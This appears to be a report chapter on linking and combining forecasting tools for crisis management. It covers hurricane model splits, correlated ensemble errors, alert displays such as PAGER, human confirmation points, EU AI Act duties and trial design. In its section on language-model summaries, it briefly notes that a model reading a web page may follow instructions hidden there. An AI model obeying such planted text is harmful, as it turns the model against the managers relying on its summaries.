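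Hurricane Isaias produced such a split in October 2026. The physics-based models predicted a slower, weaker storm heading for Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models predicted a faster, stronger one heading for Alabama or the Florida panhandle, as Lowry (2026) recounts in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. An equal average of the two groups would have put the landfall between these areas, at a time that matched neither group's forecast. On 8 October, the National Hurricane Center's forecasters instead still favoured DeepMind's model and HCCA, their best sources of track forecasts that year, according to *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (National Hurricane Center, 2026). Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, the next day. The main European and American physics-based ensembles had placed the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late.

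The forecasters chose well, but they relied largely on the models' track records. In KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, NHC director Michael Brennan also mentioned that the physics-based models had been inconsistent from run to run. Hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told NPR that he didn't know why the AI model gets the right answer (KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026)). Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records*, so it is weak evidence about which group of models to follow next time.

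### When the models share their errors

Averaging works because one model's error partly cancels another's. If n equally good models have errors with standard deviation σ, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average's error is

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

With five independent models, this is √(1/5) = 0.45 of one model's. If the errors correlate at 0.6, it is √(3.4/5) = 0.82. More models barely help:

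| Number of models | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.77 |

Five models with this correlation give about as much information as one and a half independent ones. A team that wrongly assumes independence will be far too confident in the average. If each model's 95% range is plus or minus 40 patients, the team will report plus or minus 18 for the average when the correct figure is 33.

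Correlation also affects whether an average can beat the best single model. Suppose one model has a typical error of 40 miles and five others have 70. If their errors are independent, the average of all six has a typical error of 27 miles, so even the weaker models are worth including. If the errors correlate at 0.6, the average has a typical error of 53 miles, and the best model does better alone. A similar effect may explain how DeepMind's model beat a consensus of good models in 2025.

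Shared data are the most obvious cause of shared errors. If a hospital's computers fail over a weekend and some admissions go unreported, every model that uses those reports will predict too few patients. The six members of the NHC's simple track consensus for 2026 aren't independent either. One regional model takes its starting conditions from the American global model, and another member is the average of an American global ensemble. DeepMind fine-tuned its model on data from the European forecasting centre, whose model is also in the consensus. Brown points out that, more generally, physics-based models produced the baseline on which the AI models were trained.

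Developers can also make models more alike on purpose. *Pandemic resilience case studies of an AI-calibrated ensemble of models* (2024), by GPAI, an intergovernmental partnership on AI, describes a prototype that gives several epidemic models the same values for the parameters they share, then combines the models. GPAI reports that the combination was more accurate than any of the models alone. An advantage of shared values is that any remaining disagreement must come from how the models work. But if the shared infection rate is too low, all the models will tend to predict too few patients, and their agreement will make the error harder to notice.

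Links between tools can create the same problem unintentionally. Suppose an ensemble combines three forecasts of admissions: one from FACS, one from a tool that receives the FACS curve over a link and adjusts it slightly, and one from an unrelated model. If FACS is 30 patients too high and the unrelated model is exactly right, the second forecast will also be about 30 too high. The average will then be about 20 too high and the median about 30 too high. If the second forecast had been independent and correct, the average would have been 10 too high and the median exactly right. The median can protect against one bad model, but not when that model's error is in two of the three forecasts.

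The person who sets up the ensemble can prevent this by checking which inputs each forecast used, if the forecast messages list them. She can then leave out the dependent forecast or count the linked pair as one. To look for unrecorded dependencies, she can compare the models' past errors week by week. If all five were too low in the same weeks, their agreement next week is not independent confirmation.

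Becker and colleagues found no clear benefit from mixing different types of model, which seems to contradict this theory. However, models of different types can rely on the same case reports, and two statistical models can make different assumptions, so comparing the models' errors directly is better than going by type.

### When to show the separate forecasts

Separate forecasts give the director more to read, and she may be tempted to pick the one she likes. In the European hub, even systematically choosing the forecasts that had recently done best brought no consistent gain, so she would probably do better with the ensemble in an ordinary week, though there are three exceptions.

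A manager needs to know about a split between models if it affects her decision. Suppose two models predict about 100 hospital admissions and three predict about 300. If her hospitals can take 400 patients, all five models support the same plan and the combined figure is enough. If they can take 200, two models predict spare beds and three predict a shortage, so she needs to know about both groups. Software can test for this by checking whether the forecasts fall on both sides of the limit. It should also check the size of the gap, since forecasts of 195 and 205 don't amount to two scenarios.

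In the second situation, the forecasts are based on different policies, which an analyst should check for before combining them. The two low forecasts may be based on schools closing and the three high ones on schools staying open. In that case the forecasts may be consistent with each other, and the director should see one ensemble for each policy. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* describes how the United States had separate hubs for the two kinds of prediction. The Forecast Hub predicted what would happen, while the Scenario Modelling Hub, which began in December 2020, produced longer-term forecasts under stated scenarios.

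The third situation is a new disease, for which there are no past errors to use in setting weights or estimating correlations. A model's good record on a related quantity is a poor substitute. According to Local 10, the European centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks well in 2025 but predicted wind speeds worse than a simple forecast based on past storms. Similarly, a model that has predicted flu admissions well for ten winters may assume the wrong incubation period for a new virus. In the first weeks, a director will probably learn more from three forecasts listed with their main assumptions than from their median, because doctors treating the first patients may already know that one of the assumptions is wrong.

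## What the manager sees and what needs a person's confirmation

A doctor can point out a wrong assumption only if she can see it. But the FACS settings, the lengths of stay and the rule for converting wards would fill several screens, and the health director has ten minutes before her meeting. The display at the end of the chain should show the health director the main result at a glance and let her find the rest quickly. Its designer also has to decide where the chain should stop and wait for a person's confirmation.

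### A display in layers

One solution is to arrange the information in layers, with the first three always visible and the fourth available on request. For the bed forecast, they might look like this (the figures in this section's examples are invented):

| Layer | Bed forecast for 23 November |
|---|---|
| Result and range | 46 intensive-care beds needed, 90% interval 35 to 60. The region has 50. |
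| What changed | Up from 39 yesterday: 5 from new hospital reports, 2 from longer stays |
| Assumptions that matter | Schools stay open. One surgical ward becomes a COVID-19 ward. |
| Each tool's contribution | The FACS curve of arrivals, CHARM's lengths of stay, the date of the latest hospital reports |

The first layer could also give the chance that 50 beds won't be enough, which is roughly one in three here.

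The second layer saves her from rereading what she read yesterday, but it needs to give the cause of each change as well as its size. A rise of seven beds is new information about the epidemic if it comes from new admissions, but not if somebody has corrected a typing error. Software can separate the causes by changing one input at a time. It reruns yesterday's forecast with today's hospital reports, which gives 44 beds, then adds the new lengths of stay, which gives 46. The share attributed to each cause is approximate because it may depend on which input the software changes first.

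The designer can choose the assumptions for the third layer by asking whether a plausible alternative would change the decision. If closing schools would reduce the need from 46 beds to 30, the director has to know that the forecast assumes open schools. She doesn't need to know where FACS places a supermarket if moving it would only raise the need to 47.

Managers may never open the fourth layer, so anything there that could change the decision, such as a missing hospital report, should move to the top automatically. This works only for problems the designer anticipated.

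### PAGER's single colour

PAGER (Prompt Assessment of Global Earthquakes for Response) is a chain of models whose final output is a single colour. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs it for earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more worldwide and gets results within about 20 minutes, according to USGS's *Earthquakes, PAGER* (2019). An upstream tool, ShakeMap, estimates how strongly the ground shook in each place. PAGER combines this estimate with the number of people living there, and a loss model uses the effects of past earthquakes in that country or region to estimate deaths and costs.

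The table combines the limits in USGS's *LossPAGER Product Documentation* with the responses suggested in USGS's *PAGER* (2010):

| Colour | Deaths | Economic loss | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | Under $1 million | None |
| Yellow | 1–99 | $1 million to $100 million | Local or regional |
| Orange | 100–999 | $100 million to $1 billion | National |
| Red | 1,000 or more | Over $1 billion | International |

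USGS explains that deaths and economic losses each get a colour, and the more severe one becomes the overall alert colour. An earthquake that killed five people and did $2 billion of damage would be red overall but only yellow for deaths. A foreign rescue team that saw only the overall colour might prepare to deploy when nobody needed rescuing.

The colour also hides much uncertainty. USGS describes the death estimates as accurate to about a factor of ten. Suppose the estimate is 300 deaths, with a 95% interval of 30 to 3,000. If errors in either direction are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, orange has about a two in three chance of being the right colour, and the remaining probability is split almost evenly between yellow and red. PAGER's one-page report therefore includes graphs showing the probability of different death tolls and costs.

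The PAGER report also carries a version number and the time of issue. From the second version onwards, PAGER produces a graph of how its estimates have changed, according to USGS. Comments describe the region's most vulnerable building types and the deaths in earlier earthquakes nearby. A manager who wants more detail can look up how many people felt each strength of shaking, or open the ShakeMap file itself.

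Before PAGER, USGS relied mainly on the experience and intuition of the seismologists on duty to judge an earthquake's impact. PAGER automates that first judgment. In a prototype for significant earthquakes in the United States, the first page is the standard automated alert, and a second page follows after a more detailed loss model has run and the two agencies responsible for the models have reviewed the results. In *Earthquake impact scale*, Wald, Jaiswal and colleagues (2011) defend acting on the rough estimate because waiting for an accurate one may increase the losses.

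USGS gives PAGER's colour alerts an accuracy rate of 95%, mainly for separating earthquakes with little or no impact from serious ones. Of the 10,513 alerts it counts between September 2010 and December 2025, 10,063 (95.7%) ended as green, 333 as yellow, 72 as orange and 45 as red. If the green alerts were mostly right, a system that displayed green after every earthquake would be about as accurate.

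Filtering out the harmless earthquakes is still useful, since it spares duty officers hundreds of reports a year. An aid agency would care more about the 117 orange and red alerts, about eight a year, and about any disasters that PAGER first marked green. The counts also refer to final alerts, whereas a manager who has to decide in the first hour has only an early version. *Accuracy Analysis of U.S. Geological Survey PAGER Alerts* (2020) applies a stricter test than whether a harmless earthquake gets the right colour. It checks whether the estimated losses are of the same order of magnitude as the actual ones.

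### The PANDEM-2 dashboard

The European project PANDEM-2 built a dashboard for epidemics, which have no obvious equivalent of PAGER's colour. It gathers many indicators in one place, such as cases, deaths, vaccinations and hospital admissions. Tighe, Ngongalah and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Developing a Tool (PANDEM-2 Dashboard) to Strengthen Pandemic Management*, describe how they designed the dashboard with its future users.

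Each indicator has its own page, with a short explanation first, then cards comparing the last seven days with the previous seven, then a map, and then graphs that the user can filter. The pages all work the same way, so someone who has learned one can use the others. Each indicator therefore has a layered display, but the user still has to combine the indicators herself.

The designers reviewed 25 existing COVID-19 dashboards and asked nine institutions about 103 variables. They then sent prototypes to users every week, and 4 to 9 people returned each feedback form. Users wanted to combine different types of data, compare periods and make their own reports. Users also found mistakes that the designers might have missed. One graph plotted restrictions on the same timeline as emotions on social media, and a user noticed that the graph seemed to link social distancing with disgust only because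 the two happened to be at the same height. A German participant asked what "beds" meant, because German hospitals count a place as available only if it also has a room, ventilation and staff.

Even a handful of users can provide good evidence about what can confuse a reader, but this evidence doesn't show that the dashboard reduces overload. Participants in a two-day exercise with a simulated avian flu said the dashboard met or exceeded their technical requirements, but Tighe and colleagues report no measurements of workload or decision quality. They acknowledge that balancing clarity against the freedom to explore remains difficult.

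They also suggest investigating whether the main indicators could be combined into a single measure of a pandemic's status. PAGER's designers had an easier task because deaths and dollars already had natural scales, yet they still showed the two separately below the headline. A single pandemic score would have to set how many school closures count as much as one full hospital, and a manager who disagreed with that weighting would need to see the separate indicators.

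### Where to put confirmation points

Suppose every result in a crisis centre needs approval before it goes to the next tool, and the tools produce 40 results an hour. A duty officer would have 90 seconds for each if she did nothing else, or 30 seconds if calls and briefings left her only 20 minutes an hour. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can do at most three an hour. She will have to approve the other 37 results without one, and the log will list all 40 as confirmed by a person.

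Errors would also be rare enough for her to stop expecting them. If one result in 200 is wrong, she will see an error about every five hours. The experiments on automated advice suggest that people check less after a long run of correct results. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the researcher Johannes Walter warning that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

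There should therefore be few approvals, and in most chains the best place for one is just before an action that is hard to undo. In the chain that ends with texts cancelling patients' operations, one approval before the texts go out could stop an error made by any of the tools from reaching patients.

But a manager can't tell from a list of 200 names that FACS predicted too many patients. The approval screen should therefore also show a figure from an earlier step that a person can check, such as last week's predicted admissions beside the actual ones. Approvals should go to people who know something the software doesn't. A surgeon could say which of her own ten patients can't wait, while the director could only approve the total.

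It also makes sense to ask for confirmation when somebody changes a setting. FACS may run every day with the same infection rate, so one approval from an epidemiologist would cover every run until the rate changes. She would also see the number that somebody typed, which is easier to judge than the curve it produces.

Preset limits can determine which of the remaining results are held for review. If they hold back 5% of the 40 results each hour, the officer has two to review and up to half an hour for each, provided she has no other work.

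The screen should make "hold" and "correct" as easy to choose as "approve". If "approve" is a large green button and rejecting a result requires a written explanation, a tired officer will approve. The region also has to decide beforehand what happens when nobody responds. The texts about surgery should probably wait for a response, but a warning for a fast flood should probably go out without one.

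### Helping a person notice an error

The software could prompt the director for her own estimate before it displays the forecast. She would have to look at the ward reports to answer, which would also keep her in practice. If she enters 60 beds and the forecast is 46, she has a reason to open the other layers.

Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment gives some idea of how asking for an estimate first might work, because participants answered before they saw any advice. The cadets seldom switched to a wrong answer, but participants sometimes rejected correct advice. Estimating first may therefore prevent some commission errors but increase unjustified distrust. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show how much difference the order made. Asking for an estimate also takes time, so it would suit a weekly decision about surgery better than 40 results an hour.

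An alert could also appear when two sources disagree, for example when the bed forecast and the ward count are far apart, or when separate forecasts fall on both sides of the region's capacity. The difficulty is deciding how much disagreement is too much. Suppose two independent forecasts each have a typical error of 6 beds. Even if neither tool has a fault, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

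√(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 beds

If the errors follow a normal distribution, an alert for differences above 10 beds would go off on about 24% of days, and staff would soon ignore it. With a limit of 17 beds, it would go off about once every three weeks.

Such alerts may help, since Skitka's students probably missed unannounced events because nothing reminded them to look. But the analysts in The Hague noticed that their files differed and still used the wrong figures, so each alert needs a named person with the time to resolve it and the authority to stop the forecast. No alert will appear when both forecasts rely on the same faulty hospital report.

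The display should also show when an input is out of date. A participant in the PANDEM-2 study explained that Finland can't report this week's COVID-19 cases until Wednesday of next week, and for some other viruses not until Friday. A card that compares the last seven days with the previous seven would be misleading. If cases are steady at 100 a day, but laboratories have reported only half of those from the last two days, the card shows 600 cases against 700, an apparent fall of 14% that is due only to the reporting delay. The card could leave out the incomplete days or mark them.

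When one tool feeds another, the screen should show the date of the original data, such as "hospital data to Saturday", as well as when the last tool ran. How quickly data become too old depends on the source. Three-day-old hospital reports may be normal, while a three-hour-old river reading is useless in a flash flood. A warning should therefore appear when an input misses its usual update, not when it reaches a fixed age.

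### Summaries by language models

PANDEM-2's partners considered presenting data as written stories but decided that keeping a separate story up to date for every decision would be too complex. A language model can now do much of that writing.

*From Data to Decisions* (Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner, 2026), presented at a geosciences conference, describes the AI Situation Room, which the humanitarian organisation iMMAP built around a system called AISHA. Before AISHA writes, it retrieves relevant documents so that its language model can use them as well as its training. It scans different sources, organises and compares the evidence, and proposes alternative interpretations. It gives each interpretation a confidence level and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Human analysts take part at critical stages.

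This is close to a layered display in words, and offering several interpretations is safer than offering one. Pizzini and colleagues say that pilots in disaster and crisis settings indicate less cognitive overload and judgments that are easier to trace. The design is promising but still needs a test, since their abstract gives no number of users, no workload scores and no comparison with analysts who worked without the system.

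A summary can mislead even when every number in it is correct. Suppose a model receives a FACS forecast of 38 admissions a day if schools stay closed, a news article that quotes the forecast, and a hospital report of 31 admissions yesterday. The model writes, "Three sources indicate that admissions will rise to 38 a day." This sentence leaves out the condition about schools, counts one forecast twice and treats yesterday's admissions as a prediction. Software that only compared the numbers with the sources would miss all three errors.

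Language models can also invent a figure, or blend two opposing forecasts into "a moderate rise" that matches neither. If someone hides instructions in a web page, a model that reads the page may follow them. A stated confidence of 70% means little until someone has checked that about 70% of such statements are true. The wording can vary between runs, so a manager who compares today's summary with yesterday's may think the situation has changed when the data are the same.

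Some of this is avoidable because FACS and CHARM produce numbers in fixed fields. Ordinary software can put these numbers into a standard sentence, along with the assumed policy, without a language model. The model is more useful for situation reports, news and messages from the field, which have no fixed form. Each sentence of its summary should link to the passage it came from.

Links let a manager check a summary against its source reports, but checking takes time. If twelve reports take three minutes each, reading them all takes 36 minutes, while reading a summary might take two. A manager who checked the summary against all twelve would save no time, but she couldn't find everything it left out without reading them all. She could check only the sentences that affect her decision, while an analyst with more time looks for omissions.

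### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the suppliers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The left column of this table lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right column, which isn't part of the law, suggests how a designer might provide for it.

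| Overseers must be able to | Possible feature |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | A record of past errors in similar conditions, warnings about missing inputs |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A request for the person's own estimate first |
| Interpret the output correctly | The range and main assumptions beside the result |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | "Hold" and "correct" buttons as prominent as "approve" |
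| Stop the system safely | A stop button that returns dispatch to staff |

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The Act calls for awareness of the bias, but experiments suggest that awareness is a weak protection. A supplier can also do little about a control room that allows 90 seconds for a check, because the organisation using the system sets that limit.

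The high-risk list covers AI for emergency calls, dispatch and triage. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples:

| AI system | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Predicts a wildfire's path and sends out crews, or clearly recommends how to allocate them | High-risk, even if staff make the decisions |
| Interprets weather risks in advance to help position crews, with analysts and a commander confirming the assessment | On the list, but exempt as preparatory work |
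| Models how a wildfire might spread, without a link to dispatch | Not on the list |
| Estimates patients' healing time for managing hospital beds | Not on the list |

The first two systems are quite similar, and a supplier could easily disagree with a regulator about where a clear recommendation begins. Adding a confirmation point can't by itself remove a system from the high-risk category, because the European Commission says that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. A person's role can help show that the software only does preparatory work, but the supplier has to demonstrate this.

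Under the draft, the Commission would also treat several AI systems as one when they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual case. A wildfire model that is unregulated on its own could become part of a high-risk system when somebody links it to dispatch software. Separable parts that don't contribute to the high-risk purpose would stay outside that system. The Act covers only AI, so it may not apply to a conventional simulation such as CHARM.

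These guidelines are not binding. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the final version will not be binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the regulation, the duties apply to the listed uses, including dispatch, from 2 December 2027. They apply to AI in regulated products, which can include triage software that counts as a medical device, from 2 August 2028.

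Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed. A fire service that buys dispatch software in early 2027 could have more than three years to prepare. Linking a new flood forecast to the software in 2028 could count as a significant change, and the duties would then apply at once.

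## Testing linked tools and supervising them in use

A fire service that links a flood forecast to its dispatch software needs to know before a real flood that the two work together. It wastes the least time and money by testing each tool alone first, then the link with deliberately faulty messages, then the whole chain on data from past crises, and finally people and tools together in a simulated crisis. A fault that an engineer might find in an afternoon by testing one tool could otherwise ruin a two-day exercise for thirty managers.

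### Each tool alone

Someone outside the team that built a tool should be able to run it and get the same results. Python Health Data Science's *Summary report* describes such a check on CHARM, the hospital-ward model. The reviewers set out to reproduce one published figure and did so in 2 hours and 11 minutes, after writing the code to draw it.

This shows that an outsider can get the published result from the published code and inputs, but not that the result is right. If CHARM mistakenly gave some patients two beds, the reviewers would have reproduced the mistake. They also left out FACS, the infection model, so they didn't check the forecast of arrivals or the file that carries it to CHARM.

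The same project compared the article by Anagnostou and colleagues with two checklists for simulation studies. According to Python Health Data Science's *Reporting guidelines*, the article fully met 14 of 24 items on one list and 8 of 18 on the other, and three items on each list didn't apply. The reviewers found no report that anyone had compared CHARM with real hospital data or with similar models, or that outside experts had judged whether its design was realistic. The developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

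The reviewers marked another test, comparing predictions with what happened later, as not applicable because CHARM isn't a forecasting model. That is fair for an article with a single example run. But a region that gives CHARM a forecast of arrivals and plans surgery around the result is using it to forecast, so it has to run this test itself.

Anagnostou and colleagues also don't give the model's starting conditions. A simulation that starts with empty wards predicts far too few patients for the first weeks, so a region has to check that its own copy starts with its current patients. The one limitation the reviewers found in the article is that the model covers only intensive-care beds. The region could still be short of nurses even if the forecast shows enough beds.

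### Faulty messages on purpose

*Fault injection* means putting errors into a system deliberately to see how it responds. For a link, the two teams write down what should happen to each faulty message, then send it and compare:

| Message to CHARM | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A forecast of infections, correctly labelled | Reject it and alert a named person |
| A forecast of infections, labelled as admissions | Hold it, because it is far from last week's actual admissions |
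| A forecast with no region | Reject it, and never assume the whole country |
| A forecast from a training exercise | Keep it out of the real bed plan |
| A correction, followed by the older forecast it replaces | Use the correction and ignore the older forecast |
| No forecast by the agreed time | Mark yesterday's forecast as old and raise an alarm |
| A forecast that is 30% too high | Probably accept it, since nothing looks wrong |
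| A correct forecast of three times last week's admissions | Hold it for a quick review, then pass it on |

The test should include the forecast that is 30% too high, even though no format check will stop it, so that the teams know which errors they must catch another way. It should also include the correct forecast of a surge, because a link that stops every unusual message would pass all the other tests but be useless in an epidemic. The teams should therefore count both the faulty messages the link let through and the correct ones it blocked.

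Testers should inspect each message where it arrives, because in the Los Angeles County alert the area disappeared after staff entered it correctly. They should also disconnect the network while a message is being sent, and check that the alarm reaches someone's phone at four in the morning.

A link that stops every faulty message in a test may still let some through in use. If it stops all of 60 randomly chosen faulty messages, the true share that it lets through could still be as high as about 5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of messages). Engineers also test the faults they have thought of rather than a random selection, and they probably built the checks with the same faults in mind, so someone from another team should write some of the messages.

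### The whole chain on past crises

The next test is to run the chain on an earlier epidemic and compare its forecasts with what happened. FACS should receive only the data available on each day, because hospitals often correct their reports weeks later, and using the corrected figures would make the chain look better than it would have been at the time.

Running CHARM twice for each date, first with the FACS forecast and then with the actual arrivals, shows how much of the error comes from each tool. Suppose the region needed 68 beds and CHARM predicted 53 from the FACS forecast. If it predicts 64 from the actual arrivals, about 4 of the 15 missing beds are due to CHARM and 11 to FACS. (These figures are invented, as are those in the examples that follow.) The split is only approximate when the forecast is close to the threshold for converting a ward.

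The replay should also test the intervals. With 90% intervals, about 18 out of 20 should contain the actual number. If the intervals are right and the forecasts are independent, 15 or fewer will contain it only about 4% of the time. But 20 weekly forecasts from one wave aren't independent, because a wrong infection rate can cause errors in ten of them in a row. Three or four separate waves would be much better evidence, and at least one should be a wave the developers didn't use to adjust the models.

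### The DRIVER+ trial method

A replay can't show whether a director would notice a wrong forecast, so the last test needs people. DRIVER+, an EU-funded project on innovation in crisis management, developed a method for such trials. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published it as a workshop agreement, numbered CWA 17514, which the interested parties approved but which isn't an official standard. CEN's *Systematic assessment of innovative solutions for crisis management* (2020) divides a trial into three phases:

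| Phase | What the organisers do |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Identify a gap in what responders can do, set a measurable objective, write the trial questions, plan the data and their evaluation, write a scenario and choose the tools |
| Execution | Hold a planning meeting, test the technical set-up in dry run one, rehearse everything in dry run two, then run the trial |
| Evaluation | Check the data, analyse them, draw conclusions and publish the results |

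Dry run one includes a test of whether the tools exchange information, so it is a good time to repeat the faulty messages on the equipment the trial will use. After dry run two, the organisers confirm or drop each tool.

The comparison depends on a *baseline*, a chart of how people do the job today, including who passes which information to whom and how. A second chart, the "innovation-line", adds the new tool. For the bed forecast, the baseline might show an analyst who emails the FACS curve to a hospital planner, who types it into a spreadsheet and phones the director with the result. A link removes the email and the typing, but it also means the analyst and the planner no longer look at the curve. Drawing both charts makes that loss easy to see.

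The organisers then need baseline figures, which CEN allows them to take from records of a past event, a run of the same scenario with the existing tools, or a simulation. CEN considers past records close to ideal because they are realistic and cheap, and simulation the hardest option because the organisers would have to model how people behave. For testing a link, a run with the existing tools is probably better than past records, because an old log may show when a director cancelled surgery but is unlikely to show which wrong forecasts she read and believed.

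The method measures a trial in three "dimensions", which help to explain a bad result. If the director decides an hour too late, the cause may be the tool (the link was slow), crisis management (her region's rules require two signatures) or the trial itself (the Wi-Fi failed). CEN also wants the person in charge of evaluation to have no other role in the trial, and would exclude practitioners who helped to prepare the trial from the run, because they may be biased.

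By design, the results apply only to one organisation and one scenario, and CEN allows only rough predictions about others. A link that did well in a trial in Lithuania therefore needs another trial in Romania.

### The version for pandemics and machine learning

STAMINA adapted the DRIVER+ list of crisis-management functions to pandemics and called the resulting method STADEM. A draft plan from CEN (2022) proposed turning it into an agreement for national planners and first responders. The method would be voluntary and would not change national healthcare rules. The published agreement, CWA 18105, was narrower. Its title, *Assessing machine learning-based pandemic crisis prediction and management tools in STADEM trials* (CEN, 2024), limits it to one type of software.

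The agreement applies the trial method throughout the life of a machine-learning tool, from definition and development through verification, deployment, monitoring and updating. Testing continues after the tool goes into use, which is a useful addition because a DRIVER+ trial is a single event. In STAMINA, the agreement fits the early warning system, which learns patterns from past outbreaks. FACS and CHARM are simulations, but a region could also take them through the same stages.

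CEN warns that in a pandemic the future may have little in common with the past, and that the same problem affects tools whose developers relied on past evidence. This is a serious objection to replaying old epidemics as a test, because a chain that forecast three COVID-19 waves well may fail on a disease that mainly puts children in hospital. Trial organisers can at least invent such a disease for the scenario and see whether anyone notices that the forecasts no longer fit.

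Two other CEN agreements cover related topics. *CWA 18009:2023* (2023) gives guidance on collecting and analysing data from exercises of any type, including trials. *Guidelines for Disaster Risk Preparedness Solutions* (2026) addresses how projects document and maintain their tools, but excludes response operations.

The original method may soon lose its official status. Under CEN's rules, a workshop agreement lasts at most six years before CEN decides whether to withdraw it, and CWA 17514 reached that age in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *CWA Download Area* offers it alongside agreements published in 2026. A region can follow the method even if CEN withdraws the agreement, but should check its status before citing it in a tender.

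### What the European exercises have shown

Published summaries show that the exercises were planned or took place, but contain very little about their results. CORDIS announces 12 small demonstrations and one large cross-border exercise in its report on STAMINA's second period. *Demonstration of intelligent decision support for pandemic crisis prediction and management*, by C3M, the group that adapted the trial method for the project, states that the 12 regional trials were meant to assess the tools' impact. Neither summary gives figures for workload, errors, or how the tools performed when linked. CORDIS also lists evaluation reports for the trials' successive phases, which are the most likely place to find any such figures.

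KIOS's *Part II Testing and Evaluating AI Technologies for Disaster Management* (2022) reports that the DRIVER+ project tested and refined the method at five large events. These training slides promote the method and present the work of a partner that helped create it and coordinated all the trials. They are evidence that organisations can carry out such trials, but not that linked tools help managers.

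The word "validated" needs particular care because it can refer to very different results. Participants in an exercise may find a tool useful, finish their work sooner, or catch the tool's mistakes. CORDIS describes all the dashboard tools of another EU pandemic project as validated, based on a table-top exercise and a functional one. *D6.5*, an evaluation report on a pandemic dashboard, describes qualitative and quantitative measures, as well as tests of whether the dashboard worked with established systems. That is a better plan than a satisfaction survey alone, but the results Tighe and colleagues report from the PANDEM-2 exercise were participants' opinions.

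An authority considering a link should ask its developers how long managers took with and without it, how many wrong results managers accepted, and how many people took part in the trial. If the developers report only that 85% of participants would recommend the tool, they have measured whether people like it, not whether it makes them faster or more accurate.

### A trial of raw outputs against linked results

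A trial would answer those questions for the bed forecast. The organisers randomly divide health directors and their deputies into two groups and give both the same simulated outbreak. One group receives the raw outputs of FACS, CHARM and the early warning system, while the other receives the linked bed forecast and can open the results behind it. Everyone also gets the daily ward reports and decides each simulated week whether to cancel surgery.

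Some forecasts contain planted errors. In one week, for example, FACS uses an old settings file and predicts half the true number of arrivals. The ward reports must contain enough evidence for either group to detect the error, because otherwise finding it would depend on luck. The organisers should also plant an event that no tool reports, such as a burst pipe that closes a ward, to test for omission errors.

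Errors in the link are harder to compare between the groups. If CHARM reads infections as admissions, the error affects only the group with the link. The group with raw outputs will make its own mistakes, such as copying a number from the wrong column. The organisers should compare acceptance rates only for errors that both groups could encounter, and use the measure of decision quality to assess the effects of the others.

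| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Time | Software logs the minutes from the arrival of the forecasts to the decision |
| Load | Participants fill in the NASA-TLX questionnaire after each session |
| Decision quality | Evaluators use the scenario's true figures to count patients without a bed and operations postponed for nothing |
| Wrong results accepted | Evaluators count the planted errors that participants relied on |
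| Correct results rejected | Evaluators count the correct forecasts that participants overruled |

The evaluators can't tell from a participant's decision alone whether she relied on a wrong forecast, because she might keep surgery going for some other reason. She should also write down how many beds she thinks the region will need. If FACS has halved the arrivals and her number is close to the faulty forecast, she has accepted it.

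The organisers should agree before the test on what result would make them reject the link. Otherwise, whoever paid for it will be tempted to call the test a success whatever the result. Suppose the link saves 15 minutes per forecast but raises the share of wrong forecasts that people accept from 30% to 50%. If one forecast in 100 is wrong, then over 500 forecasts the link saves 125 hours and leads people to accept one extra wrong forecast. A region might accept that trade-off for ordering gloves but not for cancelling surgery.

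### How many people it takes

Telling 30% from 50% takes more people than most exercises have. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two acceptance rates and p̄ their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the number of independent judgments in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.5 and p̄ = 0.4, this gives (1.358 + 0.570)² / 0.04, or about 93 in each group. If each participant meets one planted error, the trial needs 186 people. Detecting a difference between 30% and 40% would take about 356 in each group.

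A trial with 10 people in each group can easily mislead. If 3 of 10 accept the error with raw outputs and 5 of 10 accept it with the link, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 65% of the time. The organisers could report "no significant difference" even if the link raised acceptance of the error by 20 percentage points.

Giving each person several planted errors reduces the number of participants needed, but not proportionally, because a careless participant tends to accept all of them. If each person judges m errors and the correlation between one person's judgments is ρ, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgments as it would with one error per person. With six errors each and a correlation of 0.3, it needs 2.5 times as many, or 233 per group, which takes 39 people per group and 78 in total. If people decide in pairs, each pair counts as one participant.

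The cheapest design has everyone work both ways, with half starting on the raw outputs and half on the link. Comparing each person with herself removes most of the difference between careful and careless people. With three errors in each half and the same correlation, the number of people falls to about

93 × (1 − 0.3) / 3 ≈ 22

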